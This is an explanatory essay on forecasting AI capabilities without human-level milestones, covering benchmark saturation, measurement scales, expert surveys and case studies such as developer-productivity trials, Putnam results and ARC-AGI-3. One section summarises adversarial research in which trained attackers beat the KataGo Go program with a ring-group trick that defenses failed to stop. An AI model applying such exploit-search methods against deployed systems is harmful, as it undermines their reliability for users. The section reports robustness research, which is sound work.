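# Forecasting near-term AI capabilities without human-level benchmarks as reference points

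## The four ways human performance enters an AI forecast

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do by a future date, and how well. Many of the best-known forecasts ask when AI will become "human-level", meaning that it performs as well as people on a task or set of tasks. The phrase has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the people, the tasks, and the tools and time the people get. It is often unnecessary for forecasts about the next few years, since forecasters can work from the scores, costs and finished work of existing systems. "Short term" here means the coming months, and "medium term" means up to about five years.

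### Capabilities, tests and training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as something a system can do, together with how well it does it and under what conditions. "AI can fix software" is therefore an incomplete description. A system that repairs nine in ten faults in short programs has a different capability from one that repairs one in ten in a large program.

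A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. TerminalBench, for example, consists of jobs that a programmer would do by typing commands into a text window. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six AI models on 86 of these jobs. Small programs called unit tests marked each result as a pass or a fail, so a model that passed 43 jobs would score 50%.

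A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near its maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. If the five best models all score between 93% and 95% on a test of 400 questions, their order may be due to luck. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines *R* as the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the error expected from a test of limited length. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to that error.

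By this method, nearly half of 60 well-known language benchmarks show saturation, but the label depends heavily on one setting. To stop very long tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root. In the example above, 400 questions then count as 20, which gives an expected error of about 7.5 points and an index of 0.93, "very high". With all 400 questions counted, the error falls to about 1.7 points and the index to 0.24, "low". The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is much steadier than the labels. The index also measures only how tightly the top models cluster. Five models clustered at 30% would get a high value too, and Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation, since a better model could still pull away. The definition doesn't use human scores, and models that pass the human score on a test can still differ clearly from one another.

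Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it enormous amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the text better. It learns, for instance, to give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". Post-training comes next and includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for outputs that score well. For example, they might have it write a short program and reward it if the program passes unit tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining, but improvements during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs. A forecaster who tracks only model size can therefore miss much of the improvement.

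A system's inference budget is the computing, attempts, tools and money it may use while doing a task. Evaluators usually measure the computing in tokens, the fragments of words that a model takes in and puts out. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded a failure, and a forecaster could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the models lacked the ability. A larger budget does not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

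### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that someone can later check has six parts, as in this invented example: "There is a 70% probability that by December 31, 2027, a publicly available AI system will repair at least 80% of 200 newly collected software faults, for no more than $5 each."

- The target is the ability in question, here repairing software faults at a stated cost.
- The yardstick is the share of the 200 faults repaired. Any measure will serve if forecasters can place AI systems of different dates on it and read off a trend.
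- The threshold is 80%.
- The date is the end of 2027.
- The probability is 70%.
- The resolution criterion is the rule, fixed in advance, that settles whether the forecast came true. It has to name who runs the test, what counts as a repair, how many attempts the system gets, and what happens if nobody runs the test at all.

The target is harder to define than it seems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, separates three events that forecasters often confuse: a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it; people build it into widely used products; and it begins to change the economy or society measurably. Two forecasters can give dates many years apart and both be right if one means the first event and the other means the last. The words "publicly available"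 in the invented forecast rule out a system that only its developer can use.

The number of attempts needs the same care. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to a task, and in one version of the experiment told them after each submission whether it was correct. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do with help from a checker, but a poor guide to how it will perform on work where no checker exists.

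Precise resolution criteria can also make a forecast narrower than the question its readers care about. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus need questions that someone can settle. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this pushes the platforms toward narrower, easier targets, and so toward earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions.

### Target, unit, analogy and judge

People can play four roles in a forecast, and each role enters at a different place.

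A forecast can use human performance as its target, for example "as good as an expert". The threshold is then a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. Testing a different group, or giving the same group more time, changes the threshold even though no AI system has changed.

Human performance can enter a forecast as the unit of measurement, as in "a five-hour task". Five hours is the time a person would need for the task, not the time the system worked, and it doesn't imply that the system resembles that person. AISI's 20-hour attack is a measurement of this kind. Time horizons extend the idea to many tasks at once by giving the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability. A scale in human hours has no built-in maximum, so a system's score can keep rising after the system has passed every person on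 some other measure.

An analogy with people is harder to spot because it need not appear in any of the six parts. It may appear only in the conclusion someone draws, such as "it passed the exam, so it can do the job". That inference is often sensible for a person, because someone who passes a difficult law exam usually also has many abilities the exam didn't test, such as noticing that a client has sent the wrong document. An AI system that passes the same exam may lack those other abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the capabilities of current systems "jagged" and cites work in which accuracy on math problems fell when researchers added irrelevant information.

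People can also judge the AI's work, as when a forecast resolves on whether a client accepted it. Human judgment is then part of the resolution criterion, and nobody has to measure how well another person would have done the work. Some cases combine human and automated judgment. In HealthBench, physicians wrote the scoring rules, and in the runs by McFadyen and colleagues a language model applied them.

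A forecast can drop one of these roles and keep another. The software example shows how:

| Wording of the forecast | Role that people keep |
|---|---|
| A system will repair software faults as well as a professional programmer does | Target |
| A system will repair half of the faults that take a programmer five hours, as checked by unit tests | Unit |
| The people who maintain the software will accept 80% of a system's repairs | Judge |
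| A system will repair 80% of 200 listed faults, as checked by unit tests | None of the four |

Anyone who reads the last line and concludes that the system could replace a programmer has brought the analogy back in.

The last wording allows cheap, repeatable comparisons. McFadyen and colleagues could run models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on the same programming tasks with the same budgets, without recruiting programmers for comparison. But people still chose the 200 faults and wrote the unit tests, and a repair can pass every test while being so badly written that no maintainer would want it. The third wording is probably more informative for somebody who wants to know whether a software company will save money.

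### What a scale must have before "acceleration" means anything

Forecasters often want to know whether progress is speeding up, which requires a scale that does more than rank. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by what can meaningfully be done with their numbers, and temperature illustrates the three types that matter here.

Numbering cold, cool, warm and hot days from 1 to 4 gives an ordinal scale. The numbers show the order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. But zero Celsius is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as the absolute temperature scale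 does, so 300 kelvins is twice 150.

Progress has accelerated if the latest year's gain is larger than the previous year's. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are a yardstick's readings in three successive years, this means (*x*₃ − *x*₂) − (*x*₂ − *x*₁) is greater than zero. On an interval scale, units can change only by *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, which multiplies the expression by *a* and preserves its sign. On an ordinal scale, any relabeling that keeps the order is equally valid, so the sign can flip.

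This happens easily with benchmarks. If the best models of three successive years solve 40, 50 and 70 tasks on a 100-task test, the gains of 10 and then 20 look like acceleration. If the test's designer then adds 30 tasks that only the second and third models can solve, the counts become 40, 80 and 100 out of 130. The gains are now 40 and then 20, so the same three models seem to show a slowdown.

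A benchmark score is a ratio scale when it is read as a count of tasks solved. But when forecasters use raw scores to measure ability, *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a summary of Stevens's later classification, lists them as ordinal. Capability indices, which estimate one number for a model from its results on many tests, are partly an attempt to improve on raw scores.

A ratio scale also has equal intervals, so forecasters can use it to describe acceleration, but they have to specify whether they mean absolute or proportional growth. If the length of task that systems can finish doubles each period, from one hour to two, four and then eight, the number of hours added increases each time while the proportional growth rate stays constant.

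Not all statisticians accept this scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who use the scheme ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. Stevens himself admitted that treating ordinal numbers as if they had equal steps often leads to useful results. Forbidding forecasters from drawing a line through benchmark scores therefore seems too strict, though a bend in that line is much weaker evidence than the order of the models along it.

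### How "human-level" became the usual milestone

Surveys of experts did much to establish the phrase. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, trace such surveys back to the AI researcher Donald Michie, who asked 67 computer scientists, in a poll published in 1973, how many years remained before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". In their own 2012–2013 survey, Müller and Bostrom tried to avoid the phrase because they found it elusive and likely to put respondents off. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should perhaps have specified "most" as well.

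Later surveys kept the abbreviation HLMI but changed its definition. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the H stood for "human-level". Most of its respondents were asked about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, with the median person paid to do each task as the comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), whose respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047, again required every task. Specialists confuse these definitions too. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI in their summary as outperforming people at every task, but elsewhere attribute the much weaker "most human professions" wording to the 2024 paper's survey.

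Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) brought the same comparison into wider use, and they vary just as much. Of the definitions that Sarma and colleagues collect, one requires AI to match a well-educated adult, and another requires it to match the best human professional in each field.

In an early objection, AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, warned that the first human-level system would in practice probably be superhuman. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, also from AI Impacts, explains that if a machine's skills develop at different rates, the others will be far beyond the human level by the time the slowest one reaches it, as arithmetic already is. AI Impacts also noticed that some writers use "human-level" to mean a machine that can do what a person does, whatever the price, while others mean one that does it for a person's wage. The gap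 between the two could be large, and a forecast about jobs depends on the second.

*Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a forum post, argues that writers should drop the term because intelligence has many dimensions, people differ widely along each, and the supposed threshold may not be where anything important happens. One commenter defended the term as useful for imagining systems that are neither obviously below nor above people. That is a fair defense for thought experiments, but the term doesn't help settle a near-term forecast.

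Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposed a milestone defined by effects, "transformative AI", which would bring about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that some kinds of AI might do this without human-level cognitive abilities. It also cites a precedent from 1965, when Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, discussed machines that could take over any human function in an organization and treated their impact in purely economic terms. Karnofsky's definition doesn't use human performance as the target, but a change that large is far too coarse a milestone for a forecast that somebody has to score within five years.

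## Where expectations based on people have been wrong

Analogies with people have led forecasters to expect both too much and too little of AI, and chess is an example of both mistakes. According to Second Thoughts' essay *The AI Progress Paradox*, people in the early days of computing thought a machine would have to master "thinking" before it could play chess. The only chess players they knew were humans, who can also do many other things. Programmers then wrote decent chess programs that searched through possible moves and had very little to do with general intelligence. Anyone who held the old view would have predicted these programs too late and overestimated what would follow from them.

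### One correct answer as a guide to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Online participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a given question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. They made 18,972 judgments across 79 tasks, from law and economics questions to reasoning puzzles. Vafa and colleagues call the pattern in the revisions the "human generalization function".

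For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change anyone's expectations about the other. A right answer about a television sitcom, for instance, barely changes how well people expect a model to do arithmetic. But the revisions people did make were regular enough for a small language model to learn to predict them. After a model gets a chemistry question wrong, people tend to reconsider whether it can handle a question about metabolism, as a sensible teacher would with a student.

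Language models have often answered one question correctly and then failed another that a person with the same ability would be expected to get right. Meta's Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly, then failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also kept track of players who swapped positions on a soccer team, then failed a very similarly worded question.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their answers matched such expectations. Let *y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *b* be the probability of success that a person would give, as the small predictor estimates it. Each question then scores

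*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

and a final step rescales the average to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α expresses the cost of trusting a wrong answer. Setting α to 1 suits someone who uses a model whenever success seems likelier than failure, and GPT-4 then had the best score of the eight, 0.569. Setting α to 99 suits someone who wants to be at least 99% sure. GPT-4 then had the worst score, 0.379, while Alpaca, a far smaller model, had the best at 0.392.

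That reversal is easy to overrate, because the gap is only 0.013 and the estimate rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores themselves are more informative. At α = 99 nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so a score near 0.38 means people would have given the model roughly a 60% chance of success on questions it got wrong. This was true of all eight models.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

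A forecaster can also assume that a system which solves hard problems will solve easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and editing or reformatting text. They placed all the questions on one difficulty scale using people's estimates of how likely an average person would be to fail.

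The models made more errors as questions got harder for people, but there was almost no range of easy questions that they reliably answered correctly. None of Meta's LLaMA models got even 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, although its answers to easy science questions were nearly perfect. Zhou and colleagues describe models that add 50-digit numbers but fail when a user types "Add 3913 and 92", which is easy for any person who can do the longer sum.

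These models are now outdated, and the study excluded models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, have since become standard. Several studies from 2026 compare their errors with people's, with mixed results.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 models answered questions about everyday causes and effects. People and models tended to make similar mistakes, and small changes in wording caused errors in both. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 outperformed the human participants, with 90% and 87% correct, but their answers resembled people's less. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a similar divergence from people in competition mathematics. As models reasoned more, they solved more of the problems that people find hard, and human difficulty became a worse predictor of which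 problems they would fail. The length of their written reasoning still tracked human difficulty, so it was also a poor predictor of failure.

Other comparisons found more agreement. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), people and fairly small models had to understand computer programs deliberately made hard to read. The reasoning models' accuracy correlated with people's at 0.30 to 0.47, while models without reasoning training showed almost no correlation. Even at 0.47, people's ranking of the tasks accounts for only about a fifth (0.47²) of the variation in the model's.

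*The Shared Word* (November 2026) covers 200 Dutch word puzzles, each with three human judgments. Models generally did better on puzzles with more correct human judgments. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers reviewed those puzzles by hand and found no single cause.

Models can also do worse than human performance would suggest. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) covers puzzles in which the solver must find words that satisfy spelling rules. About 83% of human solvers found "loll", but the models missed it 98% of the time. The models also missed "data" and "papa" in more than 92% of cases, though both words are in their vocabulary. Puzzle difficulty was more similar between models than between any model and people. This suggests that another model is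 a better reference point for a forecaster than a person is, but only tentatively, because the two comparisons used different levels of detail.

Two further results limit any general rule. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models with the official error rates on South Korea's university entrance exam and finds that extra compute at inference changes which questions a model gets right, as well as how many, so the match with human difficulty can shift with the inference budget. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) studies models that grade short written answers and finds that the items human graders disagreed on were not reliably the ones the models did badly on.

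How hard a task is for people partly predicts whether models will get it wrong. It's a reasonable starting guess when nothing better exists, but a model can still fail any particular task that people find easy.

### Superhuman Go programs and a trick that novices can avoid

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, lost to a program that ordinary amateurs can beat. Nobody would expect that of a human player who beats every professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained the weaker program specifically to defeat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo stronger than any human player.

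The attacker won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo did not detect the danger to the group until it was too late to save it. Letting KataGo search further ahead helped somewhat, but it still lost 72% of games when searching ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the strategy from the recorded games and used it, without a computer's help, to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs.

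A human professional who lost this way would need one short lesson, and even a novice can learn the defense easily. KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to its training, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this training and two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Training could protect a program against attacks it had already faced, but not against a newly trained attacker, and most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. The May 2024 version of KataGo lost 56% of games to one of them. Tseng and colleagues also put a version through nine rounds of attack and defense, then trained a new attacker against it using less than 5% as much computing power. At a moderate search setting, that attacker won 81% of games. A program with a different kind of neural network also lost to the ring.

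These attackers could play KataGo as often as they liked while looking for a weakness, which no opponent of a human professional can do. The results don't affect KataGo's strength in ordinary games, and a forecast of its average win rate against people would have been right. But it would have been wrong to infer from human players that a program this strong would have no weakness simple enough for an amateur to exploit.

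### The developers who expected to save a quarter of their time

In early 2025, AI systems were doing very well on programming tests, and most people assumed they would help professionals work faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested this assumption with a randomized trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

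The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. But the jobs took 19% longer with AI.

The human analogy is looser here than in Go. Someone who saw the test scores might have expected AI to be useful on any project, as they might expect of a colleague who solves difficult programming exercises in minutes. But the developers also misjudged their own experience. After finishing the work, they still mistakenly believed that AI had made them 20% faster. A better theory of how AI differs from people would not have corrected that mistake, because the developers needed to time their work.

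The slowdown was also specific to its setting. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 Google engineers, who finished a complex task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error. The engineers used older tools than METR's developers did. They all worked on a task the researchers had set, while METR's developers worked on code they already knew extremely well.

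The slowdown found in METR's first trial didn't last. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) described a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't establish a speedup.

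METR believes the true effect was larger, because AI had become so useful that the experiment could no longer measure it reliably. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are likely the ones where AI saves the most time. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that recent models do speed developers up materially.

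Estimates of the size of the effect remain poor. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers thought that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. The first trial showed why such reports shouldn't be taken at face value, and METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Still, the direction is fairly clear, and a forecaster who took the 2025 slowdown as a lasting fact about AI and expert programmers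 would have been wrong within a year.

### Mathematics came decades early

People need years of training to do advanced mathematics, and few manage it, while almost anyone can fold a shirt. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave dates that fit this order of difficulty. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, lists their median answers beside those from a 2022 repeat of the survey. The 2016 respondents expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best people by mid-2021, and to match the top competitors in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, thirty years later.

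| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the top Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 | Within ten years | December 2025, given extra time |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | About 2045 | September 2026 at the latest |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | Not asked | About 2050 | September 2026 |

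The 2023 dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, whose respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years and solve a Millennium-type problem in 27. The date for theorems is later than in 2022, which may reflect a different way of combining the answers as much as a change of mind. The 2016 dates are based on fewer answers than the survey's 352 respondents suggest, because the survey asked only a random subset about each milestone, in some cases as few as 24 people.

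Whether AI has met the Putnam milestone depends on how much time it is allowed. Axiom Math's program AxiomProver writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the program solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the exam in December 2025 and the other 4 in the following days. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) explains that an official proctor handed over each half of the exam only after that half had begun, so nobody could have prepared the program for those problems. The organizers' announcement, MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, gives the best score among 4,329 students as 110. Each problem is worth 10 points, so eight complete proofs would have earned 80 and all twelve would have earned 120. AxiomProver was therefore behind the best student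 when the exam ended and ahead a few days later. Those few days could decide a bet on the milestone, but they barely change how far off a forecast of 2051 was.

Even within this one exam, some problems that are easy for people were laborious for AxiomProver. Axiom lists two calculus problems and one combinatorial construction. Part of the reason is that a fact a student would call obvious can take many lines to prove formally in Lean.

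The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a question about them is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI had published a solution on September 8. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

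If every agent ran the whole time, together they ran for 880,000 hours, or about a century, in less than four days. An hour of an agent's work is not worth an hour of a mathematician's, and perhaps most of those hours led nowhere. But a forecaster who imagines one gifted person or a small group working for years will not account for 10,000 workers who can all start on the same afternoon.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people contributed more to the solution than the figures alone would indicate. That would make it a weaker example of a machine working alone, though it would still have come much earlier than the dates given in the surveys.

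Progress on folding laundry, meanwhile, was slower than predicted, and the 2022 respondents moved the expected date back to 2027. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a figure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. That average covers many chores and doesn't show how well the best robot folds a shirt, but it is far lower than the order of the 2016 dates would suggest.

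The surveys collected dates and probabilities but not reasons, so we can only infer that the human analogy influenced respondents. Alexander's reading of the answers supports this inference. In both surveys, respondents seem to have followed roughly the same pattern, placing easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium-sounding ones five to ten, and hard-sounding ones about fifty. People judge how hard a task sounds by how hard it is for people.

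### ARC-AGI-3, a test that embarrassed both kinds of forecaster

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test places a system in small game-like environments without telling it the rules, so it has to work out the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. In its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that humans could solve all the environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%.

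Someone who had watched models solve difficult mathematics, and who thought of them as very clever people, would have expected them to score far more than 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that ARC Prize had verified the perfect score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to another of his November posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Someone who had taken the 1% as a sign that models lacked a basic ability, because they couldn't do what ordinary people pick up by playing around, might have expected this progress to take many years.

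The scores alone don't show whether the models gained a broad ability to learn unfamiliar games or became good at this kind of test. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how a system will do in an unfamiliar office, though not to someone who only had to forecast the score.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reports another gap like this on 85 visual questions, such as how many separate loops are in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 9 questions right (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5, which was among the strongest models at programming, got 3.5%. Companies have released newer models since then. After ARC-AGI-3, it would be rash to assume without testing them that they still do as badly or that the gap has closed.

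### How the choice of cases affects the picture

Striking failures are easier to remember than forecasts that were about right, and several of these cases come from people looking for gaps. ARC-AGI-3 and *An Exam for Active Observers* were designed to use tasks that are easy for people and hard for models. The attackers in Go searched for the worst possible games. Such tests prove that a gap exists, but they can't show how common gaps are across the tasks a forecaster might care about.

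The mathematics cases have a subtler bias, because the most distant forecasts can so far only have been wrong by being too pessimistic. Publishable theorems and the Putnam had the two latest dates of the 32 milestones in Alexander's list from 2016. By 2026, a forecast of 2066 can have proved too late but not too early. A forecast of 2020 can have proved too early, as happened with the video game Angry Birds, at which AI had still not beaten the best human players when Alexander wrote.

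The full list of milestones is a fairer sample, because the surveyors chose it before anyone knew the results. When Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023, six were too early, six were too late, and a few were right, including the one that AI would write a high-school history essay in 2023. Human intuition about timing did quite well over those seven years. Alexander found that experts were much worse at predicting the order of events. For the 2022 survey, the correlation between the tasks they expected AI to achieve soonest and those it did achieve soonest was only 0.1 to 0.2, though AI had reached few milestones by then.

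Studies that compare people and models across a whole range of questions agree that human difficulty predicts model errors. Zhou and colleagues found this, and *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* and *The Shared Word* found a weaker relationship. The famous cases therefore exaggerate how often the analogy fails, but not how badly it can fail, since a forty-year error is just as large however someone came across it.

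### Wrong order, wrong transfer and ignored advantages

Three different mistakes run through these cases. They need different remedies, and a forecaster can make any one of them without the others.

| Mistake | What the forecaster assumes | Effect on the forecast | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order of difficulty | Systems will master tasks in the order in which people find them easy | Too early for laundry, too late for the Putnam | Scores for systems and people on the same questions, compared one by one |
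| Wrong transfer between tasks | Abilities that go together in people go together in systems | Too much trust after a success, too little after a failure | A direct test of the second task |
| Ignored advantages | A system needs as much time, and as many workers, as people do | Too late | Trials with more computing, more attempts and more copies |

In mathematics, the 2016 respondents expected AI to succeed at the Putnam before it could prove publishable theorems. That was probably the right order, but they were off by decades on both dates. Ranking tasks correctly doesn't help a forecaster predict dates if the forecaster misjudges how much work a system can do in a week.

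Someone who already has good test results is most likely to be misled by assuming that they carry over to other work. The developers in METR's first trial had seen AI do well on self-contained exercises, but their own projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality rules. Assuming that failures carry over gets less attention, though it can mislead a forecaster just as badly. A score under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March was accurate, but many conclusions someone might have drawn from it about AI capabilities in December would have been false.

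Comparisons with people most easily hide AI's speed and its ability to run as many copies, advantages whose value depends on the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an older comparison on AI research tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. The agents' speed had given them a lead that they could not yet keep with more time. Extra copies help most when there is a reliable way to pick the one good result out of thousands, such as a proof checker in mathematics.

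Copies also share their faults. A thousand human Go professionals would not all overlook the same ring of stones, and if one did, the others would soon hear about it. But a player who has learned the trick can use it against every copy of the same KataGo network, and Wang and colleagues found that it worked on other superhuman Go programs too.

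## Deciding whether the question needs a human comparison

A forecaster first has to decide whether the question needs a human comparison, and can usually tell by asking whether the forecast would change if people got better at the task while AI stayed the same. Suppose every programmer became twice as good overnight. A manager choosing between hiring programmers and relying on AI would need a new forecast, because one of the two options would have improved. A charity that wants to know when AI can turn its 10,000 scanned forms into a working database for under $100 would not need one. Only the manager's question needs a human comparison, even if both began by asking when AI will be as good as a programmer.

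### The argument that human level is only a proxy

Critics of human-level milestones think that most questions are like the charity's. They argue as follows:

1. People mostly want AI forecasts to tell them about certain consequences, such as faster research, economic change or a new ability to cause serious harm.
2. A system can have these consequences without matching people at everything, because its strengths can make up for skills it lacks.
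3. A system that does match people may still not have these consequences, because other things can hold it back.
4. The date of human-level AI may therefore be later or earlier than the date that matters, so forecasters should ask about the consequence itself.

Most readers need a forecast of AI's consequences. According to the forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, the events that deserve attention will come before machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers. But some people care about the comparison with humans for its own sake. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls a system with all of people's cognitive capabilities a "philosophical milestone".

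Games give the clearest examples of strengths making up for missing skills. The first chess programs to beat grandmasters were probably worse than their opponents at judging positions and won by searching through far more moves. KataGo could beat any professional even though it missed a trap that novices can learn to avoid. But winning is the only goal in a game, whereas research involves many kinds of work, and it isn't obvious that speed or extra copies of an AI can replace a researcher's judgment about what to try next.

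*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental taste, defined as skill in designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, by the computing time a researcher needs to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours on one chip and a model needs 20, the model has twice the expert's taste. A system with half the expert's taste could match the expert's result with twice the computing time. But it would need a longer run, because adding chips allows more experiments at once but not more rounds of learning from the results. A company therefore can't make up for poor judgment simply by testing every idea at the same time.

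In this study, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the best expert attempts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. However, the tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, and much research offers neither.

An AI's strengths are a less useful guide to full automation. Fully automating engineering will probably require a long tail of skills that AI doesn't need for most moderately long tasks, according to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late-2025 essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Partial automation can still speed up research, but by much less than it speeds up the automated work. Redwood Research estimates that engineers who effectively work ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster.

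A simple formula shows how this can happen. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times faster. With *k* = 10, a total speedup of 1.7 corresponds to an *s* of about 46%. Even infinitely fast engineering would then make the whole less than twice as fast. This is an illustration and not Redwood's own calculation, but it shows why a forecast about "faster research" has to say how much faster.

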